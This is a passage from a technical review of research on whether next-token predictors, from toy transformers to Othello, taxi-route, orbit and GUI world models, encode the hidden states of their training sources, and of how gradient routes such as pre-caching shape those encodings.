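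| Source | Smallest exact description | R² for exact description | R² for three-token approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Three hidden states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Three-dimensional, neither classical nor quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Untrained networks gave much larger errors than trained ones. On the Bloch Walk, the error in fitting the qubit's beliefs fell by more than 80 percent in the first 20 to 40 rounds of training, while the fit to the approximation stayed poor.

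Riechers and colleagues conclude that the networks discover quantum and "post-quantum" models of their data. The networks are ordinary programs on ordinary computers, and the claim is about which description their activations match. It is easy to read too much into the comparison, because the qubit model and the three-token approximation are not equivalent. The approximation ignores older tokens and makes worse predictions, so a good predictor should not match it. A hidden Markov model with infinitely many states, by contrast, would generate the Bloch Walk exactly, so no experiment on the tokens could favour the qubit model over it.

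The choice among the smallest exact descriptions makes no difference to a linear probe. Riechers and colleagues explain that the beliefs in these descriptions differ only by a linear change of coordinates, so a map that fits one can be turned into a map that fits another. The angles also depend on the coordinates, and the map had already moved the activations into the chosen coordinates, so the near-perfect R² for angles adds little to the finding that the map fits.

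Beliefs over the states of a larger exact generator, such as the 48-state copy machine, include distinctions that never affect future observations. Riechers and colleagues remove these distinctions before fitting anything. This correctly defines what an optimal predictor needs, but the experiment therefore cannot show whether a network also retains information that prediction doesn't require.

The networks therefore recovered a set of forecasts and the linear relations among them. Every exact generator of the process shares these, as Riechers and colleagues stress, and the hidden states are one of many ways to label them. The Bloch Walk doesn't show that the forecasts extend past the next token, because the next-token forecast determines the whole belief, as it does with Mess3. For a belief at coordinates (u, v) in the disk, tokens 0 and 1 have probabilities 0.25 ± 0.069v, and tokens 2 and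 3 have probabilities 0.25 ± 0.069u.

### Varying how much the tokens reveal

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* addresses the narrower question of whether a network's activations fall into a few regions that behave like the generator's states. Abdullah X's three sources differ only in how much the tokens emitted by their four states overlap. In the easy version, the first state emits its most common token 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the hard version, where all four states emit similar mixtures of tokens.

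He trained 15 two-layer transformers, five per version, until their loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible (a nat is 1.44 bits). An algorithm then sorted the activations into four clusters, and he matched each cluster to a hidden state using data not used in the final test. On new strings, he counted how often each cluster followed each other cluster and compared the resulting table with the true transition probabilities.

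| Measurement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe ceiling for naming the state | 55.7% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| Clusters | 49.1% | 43.2% | 29.1% |
| R² of linear probe for the belief state | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

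The transition error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats. A table that gave every transition a probability of one quarter would score 0.367, so the clusters in the hard version carry essentially no information about the transitions. An error of zero is unrealistic because even an ideal observer names the wrong state 44 percent of the time in the easy version, and each wrong guess adds false transitions to the count.

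Clusters from both trained and untrained networks do well in the easy version, with the trained networks only slightly ahead. Only the medium version gives evidence of learning, with an improvement of 0.049 that appeared in all five pairs of networks. Performance also worsened with difficulty under a second set of transition probabilities, with errors of 0.158 in the easy version, 0.324 in the medium and 0.466 in the hard.

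In the hard version, identifying the state from the clusters was correct only 29 percent of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most common state, yet a linear probe recovered the belief state with an R² of 0.777. The true beliefs vary smoothly, and when the tokens carry little information about the state, the beliefs stay near the middle of the range and form no separate groups, so even a network that encoded them perfectly would fail a test for four distinct regions. Abdullah X similarly concludes that the failure counts against a state-machine description and fits a smoother representation.

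He also intervened on the activations at one position. In the first test, he replaced an activation with one from another string and measured how much the network's forecast changed. In the second, he inserted a cluster's average activation and measured how far the forecast was from the correct one for that cluster's hidden state.

| Intervention (divergence in nats) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
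| Swap within the same cluster | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| Swap between clusters | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |
| Forecast error, no intervention | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Forecast error, average of the right cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Forecast error, average of a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

The raw effects had to shrink from the easy version to the hard one, because in the hard version even a perfect change of state would barely alter the forecast, so ratios are a fairer guide. A swap between clusters moved the forecast 27 times as far as a swap within a cluster in the easy version, 11 times as far in the medium version and three times as far in the hard version. Inserting the right cluster's average worked clearly better than inserting a wrong cluster's average in the easy and medium versions, but hardly better in the hard version.

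These interventions are weaker evidence of mechanism than they look. The activation that he replaced appears to be the output of the second layer, which is the last. If so, a swap substitutes one string's forecast for another's, and the test shows only that activations in one cluster lead to similar next-token forecasts, not that the network computes with four states. The source also shares the weakness of Mess3. In all three versions, the states' token distributions are linearly independent, so the next-token forecast determines the belief.

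### Random walks on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies another source in which the next-token forecast does not determine the state. A walker starts at the origin of a grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down, and must finish at a fixed endpoint. All paths that do so are equally likely. The network receives up to the first eight moves as tokens and predicts the next one. The walker's position and the number of steps taken determine the distribution over all later moves.

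One version has obstacles on the horizontal axis at ±1 and ±3. At the origin and at the points two squares to its left and right, the walker can only go up or down, with equal probability. The probabilities for the following move depend on which of the three points it started from. After going up from the origin, the walker is as likely to go left as right, but after going up from the point on the right, it is more likely to go left because it has to end at the origin.

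The transformers had one or two layers and reached the best possible loss. Right after the first attention step, a linear map could easily recover three numbers from the activations: the horizontal and vertical displacement, each divided by the number of steps, and the logarithm of the number of steps. Across 36 networks, R² ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 on held-out combinations of position and time. After the rest of the layer, R² dropped, to 0.08 in one obstacle network, and the activations aligned with the next-step forecast instead.

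The network gives left and right opposite codes, and likewise up and down. One attention head computes the displacement by averaging the codes of all the moves so far. Networks trained with different endpoints or obstacles all did this. The similarity between a free walker's network and a one-layer obstacle network was 0.82 after attention and 0.43 at the end of the layer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

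In the one-layer obstacle networks, the activations after attention distinguish the origin from the points on either side, although the next move does not depend on the difference. Later predictions cannot use this distinction either, because later positions in a one-layer transformer attend to the embeddings of the original tokens, not to what earlier positions computed from them.

Calling this a detached encoding would overstate the result. The network needs the coordinates nearly everywhere else on the grid, and the averaging that supplies them there also supplies them here. The grid-walker study similarly argues that attention recovers the position with little computation, whether or not the next step depends on it. A network can encode a distinction it doesn't need because the same computation produces one it does need. Researchers must also rule out this explanation before concluding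 that a network keeps a record independently of its use in prediction.

The order of the moves is a better test because it can be read from the tokens, but no future move depends on it once the position and time are known. The study reports that the first attention step discards this order. The evidence is that the head weights all moves nearly equally, and each move contributes a code for the move plus a code for its time, with almost no interaction between the two, so the sum is nearly the same in any order.

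A linear map in the opposite direction, from the three numbers to the activations, had an R² of 0.86 to 0.99. This doesn't show that the activations contain little else, because the researchers first averaged them over all paths to the same position at the same time, which would erase any trace of the order of the moves. Before averaging, the activations probably retain at least the last move, since the residual stream adds the attention output to that move's own code.

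Sixty recurrent networks, of two common designs, learned the same task. Nearly all reached the same loss, and the only exceptions were the smallest networks on the obstacle version. Because the networks were recurrent, they had to distinguish the three ambiguous positions. Linear maps recovered the coordinates from these networks too, but the coordinates explained only 48 to 79 percent of the variation in their activations and could not be separated from the forecast at any stage of the computation.

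The transformers and recurrent networks therefore make the same distinctions needed for prediction but arrange them differently. The unexplained variation in the recurrent networks must come from other functions of position and time, not extra memory, because the same averaging over paths applied to them. A researcher who looked only for a clean map of the grid would have found one in the transformers but not in recurrent networks that predict equally well.

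### Detail that no prediction needs

No published experiment appears to have trained a next-token predictor on a source like the richer copy machine and then tested for the previous coin against suitable controls. The closest is probably *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026). Fixed rules generate each of its 32-token sentences from the top down, replacing one symbol with a pair of symbols, then each of those with another pair, through five levels. Every symbol has eight possible pairs. Once both tokens of a pair have appeared, later tokens depend on the pair only through the symbol that produced it, so the choice among the eight pairs is recoverable but no longer needed for prediction.

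Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a transformer to the best possible loss and used regression to measure how much each token and each hidden symbol contributed to its activations. After the first layer, the activation at the end of a pair of tokens encoded the hidden symbol above the pair instead of the tokens themselves. After the second layer, the activation at the end of four tokens encoded the symbol two levels up. In later layers, the match between layers and levels was looser. The network seems to use a pragmatic encoding that drops detail as soon as a summary is enough. But a small share in a regression doesn't prove that the information is absent, and a probe trained to recover the pair's tokens might still succeed.

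Older work on recurrent networks suggests the opposite. In *On Predictive Information in RNNs*, Dong, Oktay and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the jittery motion of a particle on a spring, for which they could calculate the minimum information about the past needed for a forecast of any given quality. Networks trained in the usual way kept more than this minimum, while those trained with random noise in their internal state came close to it. Training the networks to predict up to 30 steps ahead, with a different loss, made little difference. The surplus seems to depend on whether anything in training discourages memory.

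*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes a network with more internal states than its task required. The smallest machine that can check strings against the rule the network learned has five states, but the network's activations formed eight clusters. Some of the clusters were equivalent, and merging them gave exactly the five-state machine. So the network kept some histories apart that no continuation could distinguish, even though it was trained with noise. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes internal states that merge as a recurrent network learns to track a running parity, so the number of clusters may depend on when training stops.

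*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) cites a proof that a typical transformer with standard random starting weights almost surely gives different activations to any two different inputs, and that training preserves this property. In exact arithmetic, such a transformer therefore never fully discards the previous coin, and a large enough probe could always find it. In practice, pragmatic and detached encodings are two ends of a scale, which depends on how large a trace the coin leaves and how easily a limited probe, or the rest of the network, can read it.

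The small size of these experiments also limits them. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic text. It steers one language model through a ring of eight hidden states as it writes, then trains a second model on the text. A linear map recovered the correct beliefs from the second model. But a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, without learning how one leads to the next, came within about 0.08 in R². Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current state in the recent text.

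A network trained on a small source also has room for the full belief state, so it doesn't need to encode some parts and drop others. Mess3 beliefs take up two dimensions, and the transformer's residual stream had 64. Shai and colleagues note that for board games or natural language, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

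## Experiments on board games, maps and orbits

In a board game, the moves so far determine the position, so the probe ceiling for every square is 100 percent. If a network doesn't encode the board, lack of information can't be the reason. The open question is whether a network keeps parts of the board that it doesn't need for its next prediction.

Othello became the standard test case. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves and recovered the board from its activations with nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues then did the same with linear probes by relabelling the discs. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists later studies that looked for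 positions in chess, checkers and mazes. *From Tokens to States* (2026) still cites the Othello result, with an accuracy above 99 percent, as evidence of internal representations "far richer than their token-level objective requires".

The Othello result is weak evidence for that claim. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that the full set of legal moves reveals most of an Othello board, so a probe should find the board whether the encoding is pragmatic or detached.

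Two different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves. If each move in the training games is picked at random from the legal ones, such boards are equivalent at horizon 1. Few stay equivalent at longer horizons, because a disc that makes no difference now can open or block a move later. Othello therefore mostly tests whether a model encodes distinctions that affect later tokens but not the next one. Only a disc that can no longer affect any move would be like the previous coin in the copy process, and an average over all squares does not isolate such discs.

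*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) evaluates chess models by the legal moves that follow from a position, which doesn't require looking inside the model. But a single comparison of this kind also cannot distinguish between different positions that have the same legal moves.

### Good next moves without any knowledge of the board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses a version of Connect-4 to show how badly a next-move test can mislead. The board has seven columns, and players keep dropping discs until it is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and the only illegal move is to a full column. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board. But with 1,000 rows, (1000/1001)^7, or 99.3 percent, of states have no full column, so the predictor's next move from a randomly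 chosen state is almost always legal.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that any two different states have a continuation that separates them, but it may be long. Keyon Vafa and his co-authors define the *boundary* between two states as the set of continuations that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at their last token. In one pair of Connect-4 boards, the shortest such continuation has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves are legal from both boards. Tests that stop before the boundary cannot tell the two boards apart.

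They base two kinds of score on this idea. In both, a continuation counts as accepted if the network gives every token in it a probability above some threshold, usually 1 percent.

- **Compression** starts from two histories that lead to the same state. The test samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one history and checks whether it also accepts them after the other. One mismatch means failure.
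- **Distinction** starts from two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that really separates the states.

The trivial Connect-4 predictor accepts every continuation after every history, so its recall is zero.

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The state is the current intersection together with the destination. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

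| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores had practical consequences. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced an average of one turn in ten with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell to 6 percent. The same rate of replacement did not affect the network trained on random walks.

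The contrast was similar in Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27.

Part of this contrast arises because the scores compare a network with the rules of the road or the game rather than with the source of its training data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes gives almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would have poor distinction recall. Championship transcripts may also contain clues about the players, such as their strength or a favourite opening. Two games that reach the same board could then require different forecasts, so the board would not be a causal state of that source. Random walks and synthetic games cover much more of the range of legal moves, and the networks trained on them did much better.

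That explanation doesn't account for the compression score of 0.50 for random walks. The test is strict. If each continuation had 40 turns and one turn in a thousand fell on the wrong side of the threshold, about 70 percent of states would fail. With continuations of a single turn, the network scored 100 percent. Even so, its mistakes were not random. Vafa and his co-authors drew one street map from the network's routes and another from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. The map with random errors was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

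The random-walk network also shows that a successful probe doesn't guarantee consistent predictions. A linear probe identified the current intersection 99 percent of the time, yet for half the states the network's predictions depended on the route taken there. Language models of the time showed a comparable gap on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression, which measures whether a model makes the same predictions after different sequences that lead to the same state.

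Both scores depend only on a network's output. They test whether the network makes the distinctions needed for long continuations and whether irrelevant history affects its predictions. A taxi network that stored its whole route but predicted perfectly would pass, and so would one that stored only its current location and destination. The scores therefore can't distinguish a detached encoding from a pragmatic one.

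### Which histories a network treats alike

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested trained networks on new tasks. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each state of a game, labelled 100 move sequences by the states they led to, and fine-tuned the network on them. They then recorded its answers for other sequences and repeated the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. A new sequence often has no correct answer, because its state may not have appeared among the examples. But a network that generalises by state should still give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same state.

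One score measures how consistently the network does this ("respecting state"). The other measures how far its answers differ for sequences that lead to different states ("distinguishing state"). On both scales 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. (One appendix describes the scale in reverse, but the tables mark higher scores as better.)

The simpler of the two games is a walk along a line of five positions. The tokens are left, right and stay, and only moves off either end are illegal.

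| Network | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

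(An LSTM is a recurrent network with a more stable memory. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a state from token to token.)

The pretrained networks scored low even though they had all learned their original task well enough to choose legal moves almost always. In Othello, pretraining lowered the score for distinguishing boards in all five network designs. Learning to predict moves made the transformer more likely to treat different boards alike, without improving its score for respecting boards.

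Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, a grouping they call a *next-token partition*. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 share the same legal moves, so the partition has three groups. Two tokens separate all five positions, because two steps left are legal from position 3 but not from 2, and two steps right are legal from 3 but not from 4. A pragmatic encoding with a horizon of one token would keep the next-token partition.

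The first evidence comes from networks fine-tuned to output the whole Othello board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. This is suggestive, but many squares have no effect on the current legal moves, so some wrong boards would match by chance. A fair test would compare these boards with ones that have the same number of errors in random squares, like the randomly corrupted routes in the Manhattan experiment.

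The second piece of evidence splits the score for distinguishing states according to whether the two states have the same legal moves.

| Network | Line: same moves | Line: different moves | Othello: same moves | Othello: different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
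| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

In every network, states with the same legal moves are harder to tell apart, so the partition by legal moves has some effect. But the "same moves" scores are not near zero, as they would be if the networks used only that partition. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, and there are no split scores from untrained networks for comparison.

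The partition explains little of the overall result in Othello. The transformer scored 0.624 over all pairs of different boards and 0.625 over pairs with different legal moves. These scores could be this close only if pairs with the same legal moves made up around 1 percent of the sample or less. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from pairs of boards with different legal moves, which the network had to tell apart in training.

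Another of their experiments suggests that the networks encode much more about the board than its legal moves. After fine-tuning on many games to predict which player has more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch. The legal moves do not determine the number of discs of each colour. The random-label test thus measures which distinctions a network tends to use when given 100 examples, and the network may encode others that it does not tend to use. The test's Othello scores are also narrow in scope, because all the test sequences come from ten-move openings that end on the same board.

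### Orbits and a mass that the positions hide

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and they drew their strongest conclusion from this experiment. The tokens give the coordinates of the sun and the planets at weekly or half-yearly intervals. Each coordinate falls into one of about 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), so each bin is 0.014 AU wide. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The transformer predicts orbits very well. Its squared error one step ahead is about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that nothing moves.

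Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which it did poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different, meaningless law of gravity in each of five samples of the network's predictions, but it recovered Newton's law from the predictions of an "oracle" given the true state as input. They conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics instead of Newtonian mechanics.

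How much of this counts against the network depends on what the positions reveal. The analysis that follows is an inference from the paper's settings and not a result that Vafa and colleagues report. For a star of mass M and a planet of mass m at distance r, Newton's laws give

force = GMm / r²

acceleration of the planet relative to the star = G(M + m) / r²

The path depends on the masses only through their sum. If the planet were heavier and the star lighter by the same amount, the path would be the same, although the force on the planet would be larger. In the simulations, M lies between 0.5 and 5 solar masses and m between one ten-millionth and one thousandth of a solar mass, so the planet always makes up less than 0.2% of the sum.

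| Part of the Newtonian state | Do the positions reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Planet's position relative to the sun | Yes, to within a bin |
| Planet's velocity | Yes, from several positions in a row |
| Star's mass | Yes, from how sharply the path bends |
| Mass of a single planet around a fixed sun | No |

No predictor can learn the planet's mass from the positions, and knowing the mass would not help to predict them. The same is true of the colour in the copy machine. Whether this accounts for the network's failures depends on the test.

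Unknown masses can't explain the network's errors on force vectors in our own solar system, because Vafa and colleagues divided the forces in each sequence by the largest one, which cancels both masses. Each label is then an arrow towards the sun whose length depends only on distance. For six of the eight planets, the orbit is so nearly circular that the length never falls below about 0.8. The network had the information it needed to predict these arrows but predicted them poorly, although it had labels for only 1 percent of the observations.

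The force-magnitude labels for the 10,000 systems still depend on the masses. Given the ranges in the simulations, the planet's mass accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the force. The oracle receives this mass as an input, but the network can get it only from the labels. The fine-tuning data included two labelled points from each test system, so the network could in principle have memorised a constant for each system instead of applying a law.

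A fairer oracle would know everything except the planet's mass. It would fill in an average value, and its answers would follow M/r². None of the five formulas has that form, and three don't include the distance. The missing mass therefore explains some of the error, but not why those three formulas omit the distance. The five formulas also don't show that the network applies five laws, because a search for formulas may well return a different one for each sample if the network's answers follow no simple law. The fine-tuning may have contributed to that, because the forces span a factor of about two billion and squared error gives nearly all the weight to the largest.

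In the test on random functions of the state, the labels were random weighted sums of the state's six numbers (two for position, two for velocity and the two masses). In natural units, the planet's mass barely affects such a sum, so the network's poor result counts against it. If the six numbers were first rescaled to vary equally, the planet's mass would account for about a sixth of the variation in the labels, which the network could not predict.

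Vafa and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. In a follow-up, they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave positions relative to the centre of mass. The ratio of the two distances from that centre gives the ratio of the masses. The curvature of the paths gives the sum of the masses, though only roughly for wide, slow orbits at weekly intervals. The network did no better, and the formula search returned m₁/exp(r). This is the strongest evidence in the paper against the network, because the positions leave little of the state undetermined.

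They also prompted three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with a planet's positions and ten of its force magnitudes, without saying that these were forces. Force times squared distance is constant within one system, so someone who recognised the law could calculate the remaining magnitudes from just one of the ten. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a follow-up by other researchers, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden mass by simulating planets that all orbit the same star and defining the force without the planet's mass. They first examined the original transformer and found that it represented the positions of its bins only roughly. The best linear map from its token embeddings to the coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. Training starts with 7,000 unrelated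 tokens for each axis, and the network has to learn which ones are neighbours. That could explain why the forces it predicted did not even point at the sun. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the coordinates nonlinearly.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on the coordinates as plain numbers, with noise added to the inputs. A network that could use the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network limited to the last two positions did the opposite, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one.

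The two networks may distinguish the same orbits. Because every planet orbits the same star, two exact positions a short time apart determine the velocity, and with it both the ellipse and the force. Each network could therefore have enough information to determine both, and the probes detect which one is easy to read from its encoding. Predicting an orbit requires information that determines the force per unit of planet mass, but the network doesn't have to calculate that force. The original failure could therefore occur even if the encoding kept every distinction that Newtonian mechanics makes, because such an encoding can still be a poor starting point for learning Newton's law.

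### Tasks that separate the goal from the world

In Othello, the information needed to play legally is nearly the same as the full state of the board. In 2024, Li, Cao and Cheung designed a task to separate the state of the world from the information needed to act in it. A language model reads where some objects are, where they should be and which moves it has already made, and then gives the remaining moves. In one version, the objects are in containers arranged in a row, and the model can step left or right, pick up an object or put one down.

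The abstractions contain different facts. Predicting the effect of any action requires the location of every object. Judging how good each action is requires only the agent's location, what it is holding, what is nearby, the next object to handle and the order in which to visit the containers. Choosing the best action requires only the next object and its direction. All of these facts can be recovered from the text, so the experiment tests whether a network keeps the ones its task doesn't require.

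The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Pythia, all now several generations old. Without fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached the goal in 3 percent of cases and Mistral in 2 percent. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 88 and 92 percent. Li, Cao and Cheung found that models that performed reasonably well tended to keep the goal-oriented facts rather than the full state of the world, while models that performed near chance kept little of either.

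This is some of the most direct evidence for pragmatic encodings, but it applies to only one place in the network. The probes read the activations from which the model produces its next action, and a fact missing there may still be available at earlier positions.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* studies a related question in agents with an explicit memory, without repeating the probing experiment. Learned programs decide what an agent records. For seven of the eight groups of recorded fields, hiding the group lowered the agent's success, by up to 36.1 percentage points, so the agent was using most of what the programs kept. For a classification task in a simulated science laboratory, the programs kept a small model of the objects and their locations, so a task can itself require something close to a map of the world.

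### Screens that hide the state

In the board game experiments, the predictor receives the full history. A model that receives only the current observation can lack information it needs, as *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) demonstrates with Android apps. Some agents use a "world model" to predict what a phone's screen will show after an action, and most of these models receive only the current screen. If one person copies an address and another copies a phone number, they can return to identical screens, but pasting will give different results.

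The benchmark has 800 pairs of such situations. Within each pair, the screen and the next action match exactly while the hidden state and the correct outcome differ. A model gets credit only if it is right about both. These are the percentages for one of the two models in the study, Code2World-8B:

| Input besides the screen and action | Files and other stored items | Clipboard | Ordered lists | Timers |
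|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full history | 2 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| State inferred from the history | 80 | 85 | 71.5 | 81 |
| True state | 85 | 100 | 84 | 95 |

The zeros in the first row result from identical inputs, which give the model no basis for different predictions, so they don't measure its quality. This row tests a distinction that is useful but not recoverable, like the copy machine's reserve coin. With the full history, the distinction becomes recoverable, and the model needs it for the next prediction. The failures in the second row are therefore evidence against the model, although its designers built it to work from a single screen.

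In the third row, a separate two-billion-parameter model, trained with the correct states as labels, inferred the hidden state exactly in 89 percent of cases, so the histories did contain the information. The last two rows probably overstate Code2World's ability, because a fixed program converts the state into instructions that already describe the action's result. Code2World then only has to draw the right screen, which is easier than tracking the state and applying it.

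## Experiments that change the training signal

Networks trained on Othello moves encode discs that have no effect on which moves are legal next. Probing a finished network can detect such an encoding but not show how it arose, so researchers have changed the training, either by blocking part of the signal or by adding targets beyond the next token.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why a transformer's activations at one position often contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, training shapes the activations to help later predictions, even if this does nothing for the current one. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones.

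"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" (Wu et al., 2024) tests two explanations for why a transformer's earlier activations help it predict later tokens. In "pre-caching", the network computes features that don't help its current prediction because they will help later ones. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help its current prediction also help later ones. The paper separates the two with "myopic" training, in which a later position can still read the earlier activations, but training doesn't use its prediction error to adjust them. If breadcrumbs are enough, a myopic network should predict about as well as an ordinary one. The *myopia gap* is the difference between the lowest losses that the two kinds of network can reach.

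Wu and colleagues first built a task that should produce a large gap. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. The easiest solution is for the first layer to compute each number's sine at that number's position and for the second layer to add the sines up, even though a number's sine doesn't help predict the output at its own position.

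| Loss divided by p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little or nothing about the sums. In the ordinary networks, linear probes recovered the sine of the current number after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it from the number alone, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. With p at 0.01, about 90 percent of the sines were not needed at any later position, yet the ordinary network still did far better than the myopic one.

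In language, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a network's activations reveal about the tokens it will produce later. This information fell steadily with distance on text from an artificial grammar but stayed comparatively high on a path-finding task, even in networks trained only to predict the next token.

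### Three routes for the training signal

Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, which depends on the fact that a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Choose one position and one layer, and call the activations there r. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient of the loss, and this gradient splits exactly into three parts:

- The *direct* part runs through r to the prediction at the same position.
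- The *pre-cached* part runs through r and then through attention to predictions at later positions.
- The *shared* part does not run through r at all. It still changes r, because the weights that it adjusts also compute r.

To calculate the parts, they treat r as a constant and measure how much of the gradient disappears. The part that disappears from the loss at r's own position is direct, the part that disappears from later losses is pre-cached, and the rest of the gradient is shared.

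Myopic training removes the pre-cached information. Using one set of weights before a chosen position and another from there on removes weight sharing between the two parts of the string, although later positions can still attend to earlier ones. With both changes, the first set of weights gets no training signal from the second part.

They also measure each part's effect without removing it. First they train a network and fit a linear probe, whose direction w defines a feature. Then they repeat the training run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step, the feature's distance from its final value is

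mismatch = ½(w·r now − w·r at the end of training)²

A part of the gradient has positive influence at a training step if its share of the step reduces the mismatch. Its influence over the whole run is the sum of its influence at each step.

Two toy tasks test the method. In Majority, each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then has ten tokens drawn from whichever was most frequent. The feature is the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, the last ten tokens come from whichever token most often followed an A, and the feature is whether the preceding token is A. Neither feature helps predict the next token during the random half.

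In both tasks, probes read the feature least reliably from networks that had neither pre-caching nor sharing, and restoring either one helped. All versions solved Majority with at least 96 percent accuracy, but on Conditioned Majority, networks with pre-caching scored 99 to 100 percent and those without it scored 76 percent. In Conditioned Majority, the first layer has to mark the tokens that follow an A before the second layer can count them. The marks don't help with predictions at their own positions, so myopic training never rewards them.

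### Othello discs that do not affect the next move

Rofin and colleagues then trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random Othello games. They count a disc as relevant if flipping it would change the set of legal next moves. Linear probes read relevant squares better than irrelevant ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. These are the 95 percent intervals for each part's influence:

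| Part of the gradient | Relevant discs | Irrelevant discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
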